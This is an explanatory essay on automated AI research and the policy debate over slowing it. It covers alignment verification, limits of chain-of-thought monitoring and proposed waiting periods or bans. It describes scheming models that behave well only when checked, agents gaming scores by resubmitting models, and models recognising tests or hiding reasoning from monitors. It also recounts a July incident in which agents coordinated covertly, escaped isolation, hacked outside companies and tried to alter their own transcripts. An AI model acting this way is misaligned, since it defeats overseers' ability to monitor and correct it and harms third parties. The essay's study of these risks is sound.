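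Both Anthropic experiments aimed to raise a measurable score. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because it has a single objective score, and says most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat. A lab that wants to release a far more capable model must decide what good behavior in today's tests implies about situations that nobody can safely test. That question is partly conceptual, so more experiments alone won't answer it.

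Carlsmith thinks automated researchers could do a huge amount of the checkable work first and use it to get better at judging the rest. For instance, people might be able to check physics problems at difficulty levels one and two but not three. They could train a model on level one and test it on level two, where good results would be some evidence that it also does well on level three. This test is unreliable if the model is scheming, or deliberately misleading people to pursue its own aims, because it could then behave well only on the problems people can check.

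*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that the plan could fail even without scheming. It considers a lab that uses each generation of agents to judge whether the next is safe. If human approval shapes the agents' training, their remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that people don't notice. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such mistakes, but a wrong safety assessment could lead a lab to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone found the error.

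Evidence from several papers is also hard to combine, because the papers may share the same mistakes. Suppose ten papers each find a new model safe, and each paper's method has a 20% chance of missing a scheming model. If the misses were independent, the chance that all ten would miss it would be about one in ten million. But if all ten papers relied on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory had a 5% chance of being badly wrong, the chance of missing a schemer would be at least about 5%. Agents with the same training are likely to share such assumptions, and Bowkis and colleagues don't think existing methods of scalable oversight handle this well.

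These arguments don't show that automated alignment research will fail. Human researchers share assumptions too, and a lab could use agents from different developers or have people assess the most important claims. But the August results provide little evidence about whether it will fail, because people had already decided what to measure.

### Why capabilities could pull ahead

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) argues that automation will speed up capabilities more than alignment because capabilities are easier to score. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the best models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Alignment has fewer such tests, and a model can pass them by recognizing that it is being tested and behaving better than usual. Passing a difficult coding test without being able to code is much harder,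 although agents do find loopholes.

The August study weakens this argument a little, since its agents made quick progress on alignment failures that do have benchmarks, but Chen and colleagues still expect the same imbalance. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so testing a fix would take much longer than 30 minutes on one GPU. Carlsmith points out that the difficulty of judging AI work also holds back capabilities research and many profitable uses of AI, which gives companies a strong reason to solve it. They may not solve it soon enough for alignment, though.

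Lermen also estimates how much people would have to read. Ten thousand agents writing 1,000 tokens a second would produce about 10^12 tokens a day, a tenth of what Chan and colleagues estimate OpenAI's chips could already generate. A thousand people reading full-time at 250 words a minute would read about 10^8 words a day, about one ten-thousandth of the agents' output. The assumed speed per agent is high, but even if the agents wrote a hundred times less, these people could read only about 1% of it.

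People don't need to read everything automated researchers produce, just as a laboratory director doesn't read every notebook. Reading a small sample would reveal a problem that occurs throughout the work. It would probably miss a single altered result, which might be all an agent needs to sabotage the research. In practice, labs will have to use AI to choose what people read, and they need a reason to trust that AI too.

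### Reading a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act. Researchers call this text the chain of thought and can have another model read it for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says this can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, calls the method promising but imperfect.

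In Anthropic's August study, a Claude monitor read 1,601 agent transcripts, including the reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of them. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, and one described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

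Pachocki calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work. OpenAI tries to reward only the results of a model's reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in the reasoning itself. Labs need a check like this because good behavior in training doesn't reliably carry over to new situations. In the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's agents refrained from manipulating people but took other actions outside their task and against the spirit of their training.

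Pachocki says OpenAI can rely on this kind of monitoring less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any reasoning down. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra uses a more efficient method in which part of the reasoning isn't in natural language.

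Researchers can also look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. Lermen cites tests in which about 1% of Claude Mythos Preview's transcripts mentioned that it might be in a test, while probes of its internal activity found signs of this awareness in 29%. Pachocki hopes to combine such probes with chain-of-thought monitoring. But OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how models apply their training to new situations, and Pachocki thinks it is unlikely to get one soon without help from more powerful AI, so the company may need automated researchers to help it work out how far it can trust them.

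## Should labs press on, slow down or be forbidden to automate AI research?

Pachocki wants OpenAI to build an automated AI researcher, but he thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Other lab leaders hold similar views. They disagree with their critics, and to some extent with each other, about how much labs should slow down and who should make them.

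### The case for pressing on

OpenAI gives several reasons for automating its research. Cheaper advanced intelligence would reach more people, an automated researcher could also work on alignment, and more capable systems could protect critical infrastructure and fight off dangerous agents. OpenAI adds that these reasons don't necessarily mean it should pursue rapid recursive self-improvement.

Most of the benefits would arrive without RSI, but later. Chan and colleagues note that an intelligence explosion might bring medical cures forward by years or decades. Some people will die waiting for those cures, which is a strong reason to avoid a long halt but a much weaker reason to avoid a delay of weeks.

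Pachocki thinks the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to defend against other AI. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computers, and he sees a narrow window to secure critical systems with the best models available. But Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, and Anthropic reports that the bottleneck is now patching them. A smarter model could help write the patches, but people still have to test them and install them on running systems. Defense is harder still in biology. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them out one by one.

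The defense argument supports getting good models to defenders quickly. It gives weaker support to using those models to build their successors as fast as possible, because that also leaves defenders less time to prepare. Supporters can reply that someone else will build the stronger models anyway, but the defense argument then depends on there being a race.

Pachocki says OpenAI focuses on recursive self-improvement because it is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". Its competitors are working on self-improvement too. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that it remained to be seen whether AI could improve itself without human involvement.

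Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the problem in its title. Suppose two labs each decide whether to automate their research, with outcomes scored from 0 (worst) to 4 (best). If both hold back, each gets 3. If both automate, neither gains on the other and both share the extra danger, so each gets 1. If only one automates, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever its rival does, a lab scores higher by automating, so both automate and get 1, when they could have had 3 by holding back. The race can therefore be as good a reason for governments to restrain every lab as it is for OpenAI to continue. Pachocki accepts this, writing that his case for RSI at OpenAI doesn't imply that greatly accelerating AI research is the right collective action.

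The scores in this example may also be wrong. If lab leaders believe their own warnings about losing control, automating alone might be worth 2 instead of 4, because a catastrophe would hit the winner as well. A lab would then prefer to hold back as long as its rival did, and would mainly need assurance that the rival was doing so. Some events in 2026 fit this version better. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace on September 12, Altman agreed within hours. Both companies have also delayed some training on their own. But those delays lasted weeks, and neither company has shown that it would accept a delay that made it lose its position.

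### How much slower?

Calls for a slowdown grew louder after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026. OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents cybersecurity evaluations to complete in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Axios reports that the agents also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. Altman said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI progress to give society time to "harden around" the new capabilities.

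In June, Anthropic had written that it would be good to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" while society and alignment research caught up, in a passage quoted by Scientific American. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes this as a call for labs to slow down or pause, though wanting the option to do so is a weaker position. The paper also notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing a few days earlier. That timing is a reason to watch what Anthropic does, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is right.

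The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, was also about having the option to slow down. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories from frontier AI companies, including Pachocki, Amodei and Jack Clark. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

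In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) proposes a law that would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement (RSI) by making each new model wait 60 to 90 days before it could help develop the next one. The law would also require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators embedded in the labs, and would let the government block training or releases. Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely.

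Anthropic itself has made a smaller commitment, to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. The company also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy.

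A waiting period would set a minimum time for each cycle of the loop, like the floor in Ord's analysis. If every model had to wait 14 days before it could help build its successor, at most 26 generations would fit into a year, compared with four if the wait were 90 days. A 14-day wait would hardly matter at today's pace, since a frontier training run can take three months and the previous model can continue the research during the wait. It would matter more as the loop sped up. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, the ninth doubling of software quality takes about two weeks. If each doubling needed a new model, a 14-day wait would seriously slow progress only once progress was about ten times as fast as it is now. A wait of 60 to 90 days would start to do so around the third doubling.

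Labs could also get around a rule that applies only to new models by improving a model after its main training, or by releasing many small upgrades, none of which counts as a new frontier model. A law would need to measure how much capability has grown since the last wait, however the lab achieved it.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) objects that Anthropic's 14-day wait is far too short. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and writes that Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when the only sensible thing is to stop the car. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once RSI takes off, in which case the waits would add 84 days in total. Amodei calls the 14 days a "first small step" and an experiment. He recommends that the whole industry wait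 four to six times as long as Anthropic will wait alone, which is what one would expect from a company worried about both RSI and its competitors.

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman published a different proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, and labs would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. In a commentary of the same name, Downes (2026) notes that OpenAI refers to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a way to track progress. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism would be fair if OpenAI itself decided when a limit could rise, but much less so if an outside body did.

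### Sacks, Howard and the question of who pays

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favor big companies because startups can't afford to comply. Sacks argues that a large lab with a single model family can absorb the fixed costs of audits and risk assessments, but the many businesses that build small custom models cannot.

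This is a good objection to a law that covers every model, but a much weaker one to a law that covers only frontier models, because a startup that can't afford an audit can't afford a frontier training run either. Chan and colleagues would likewise apply the strictest reporting and auditing rules to companies at the frontier of AI research ability, or above a set level of it. They worry about another kind of favoritism, in which a government uses its new powers to slow every company except the one it prefers.

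Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks's alternative is for the labs to slow down voluntarily, with product liability rather than an approval regime to hold them accountable. Liability works well when courts can trace the harm and the company can pay for it. It would do little about a loss of control that no company could pay for, and asking each lab to slow down voluntarily does not resolve the prisoner's dilemma.

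Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, proposes that the leading lab should not use its best model for frontier research. This would need no new law, and other labs could catch up without the leader giving up its products. How much the leader's research slowed would depend on how far behind its next-best model was. Switching to a model five points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index would cut research productivity by about a third, based on Cunningham and colleagues' rough figure of 9% more productivity per point. The loss would last as long as the lab stayed ahead, whereas Anthropic's wait ends after two weeks. But any rival that caught up would have to make the same promise, and labs would have every reason to argue about who was in the lead.

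### What governments would need to know

Chan and colleagues give policymakers three priorities. The most immediate is to find out what is happening inside the labs. Labs use their newest systems internally first, and existing reporting laws either don't properly cover that use or don't specify what to report. They suggest standard reports on how much of the research AI does, how fast algorithms improve, and how a company divides its research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. The spending breakdown would help outsiders make better estimates of r. Governments could also place inspectors inside labs, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants.

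Another priority is to develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion. Governments could require better monitoring before a lab scales up automated research, limit how fast capabilities grow, or work with data center operators on ways to pause particular workloads. Chan and colleagues also want countries to share incident reports and develop methods for checking each other's compliance. Their remaining priority is adaptation, which includes emergency plans, stronger medical defenses and safeguards against governments abusing AI. They want all of this ready in advance because normal lawmaking would be too slow once an explosion had begun.

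They leave open when a government should use these powers. Pachocki comes closer to an answer. He wants auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce safety standards that a lab must meet to continue development, and he expects voluntary slowdowns until those standards exist. Such standards would still need a test that a misaligned model would fail, and Pachocki's account of monitoring suggests that labs are becoming less able to provide one.

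### Where OpenAI's computing power went

OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026 provide some rare evidence of what happens when a lab limits its own research. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on, then restored it with tight restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. Computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted.

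On August 7, OpenAI restricted Astra further, to research environments with higher security, because early evidence suggested it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, but computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the analysis, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

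The two episodes had different results because the July restrictions affected infrastructure that many projects shared, while those in August affected one class of model. August shows that a limit on a lab's most dangerous model can leave its total research activity almost unchanged. It doesn't show that a lab would evade a genuine slowdown, because OpenAI was trying to secure Astra and had no reason to leave the freed chips idle. How much the switch to other work slowed progress is unclear, because OpenAI's figures cover only reinforcement learning and don't measure how useful the other work was.

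### What would a ban cover?

Some campaigners think pacing is too weak. ControlAI, a London-based campaign group, wants governments to prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement doesn't restrict research methods, so a lab could automate a great deal of research without violating it.

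A ban on automating AI research would have to specify which uses of AI count. Models already write most of the labs' code, so a ban on every use of AI in building AI would outlaw most of how frontier labs now work, including routine bug fixes. A ban only on systems that build their successors with no human help would prohibit nothing today, since Amodei says models can't yet do this, and labs might not discover that a model could do it until it had. Regulators could instead cap the share of research that AI leads, which Anthropic already estimates, but a lab could lower that share by splitting one broad request into ten narrow ones.

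MIRI's proposal would avoid much of this problem by regulating chips. The international agreement, published in November 2025, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations, roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate GPT-4 needed in 2023. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored facilities. People could keep using existing models that were safe enough.

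A fixed cap on computing power gets weaker as software improves. If training efficiency kept doubling every 4.5 months, then after a year a training run at the cap would achieve what takes more than six times as much computing power today. MIRI would therefore also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer, which again requires defining which research counts. Much alignment research uses the same methods as capabilities research, so a strict ban could stop both. MIRI would consider that a small loss because it doesn't expect automated researchers to solve alignment, but anyone who agrees with Leike would consider it a large one.

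Amodei's objection that a halt is infeasible also applies, at least in part, to his own plan. A 90-day wait that binds only American labs would give China an opening, though a smaller one than a ban would, and both policies need some way to catch cheating. A ban would give inspectors a simpler rule to enforce, but it faces much larger political obstacles, as MIRI concedes. Amodei welcomes a hotline through which the United States and China are to report AI incidents, but letting foreign inspectors into data centers would take far more trust.

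Inspectors could most easily monitor chips, which are physical objects that only a few companies can make, and the power consumption of large data centers. It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. An agent that writes code for a bank and one that writes code for the next frontier model can run on the same hardware and produce similar traffic. Reinforcement learning also looks a lot like ordinary use, because it consists largely of a model generating attempts at a task. OpenAI could track its August shift because it knew which model each job belonged to. An outside inspector would need the lab's internal records and a way to check whether the lab had labeled the jobs honestly.
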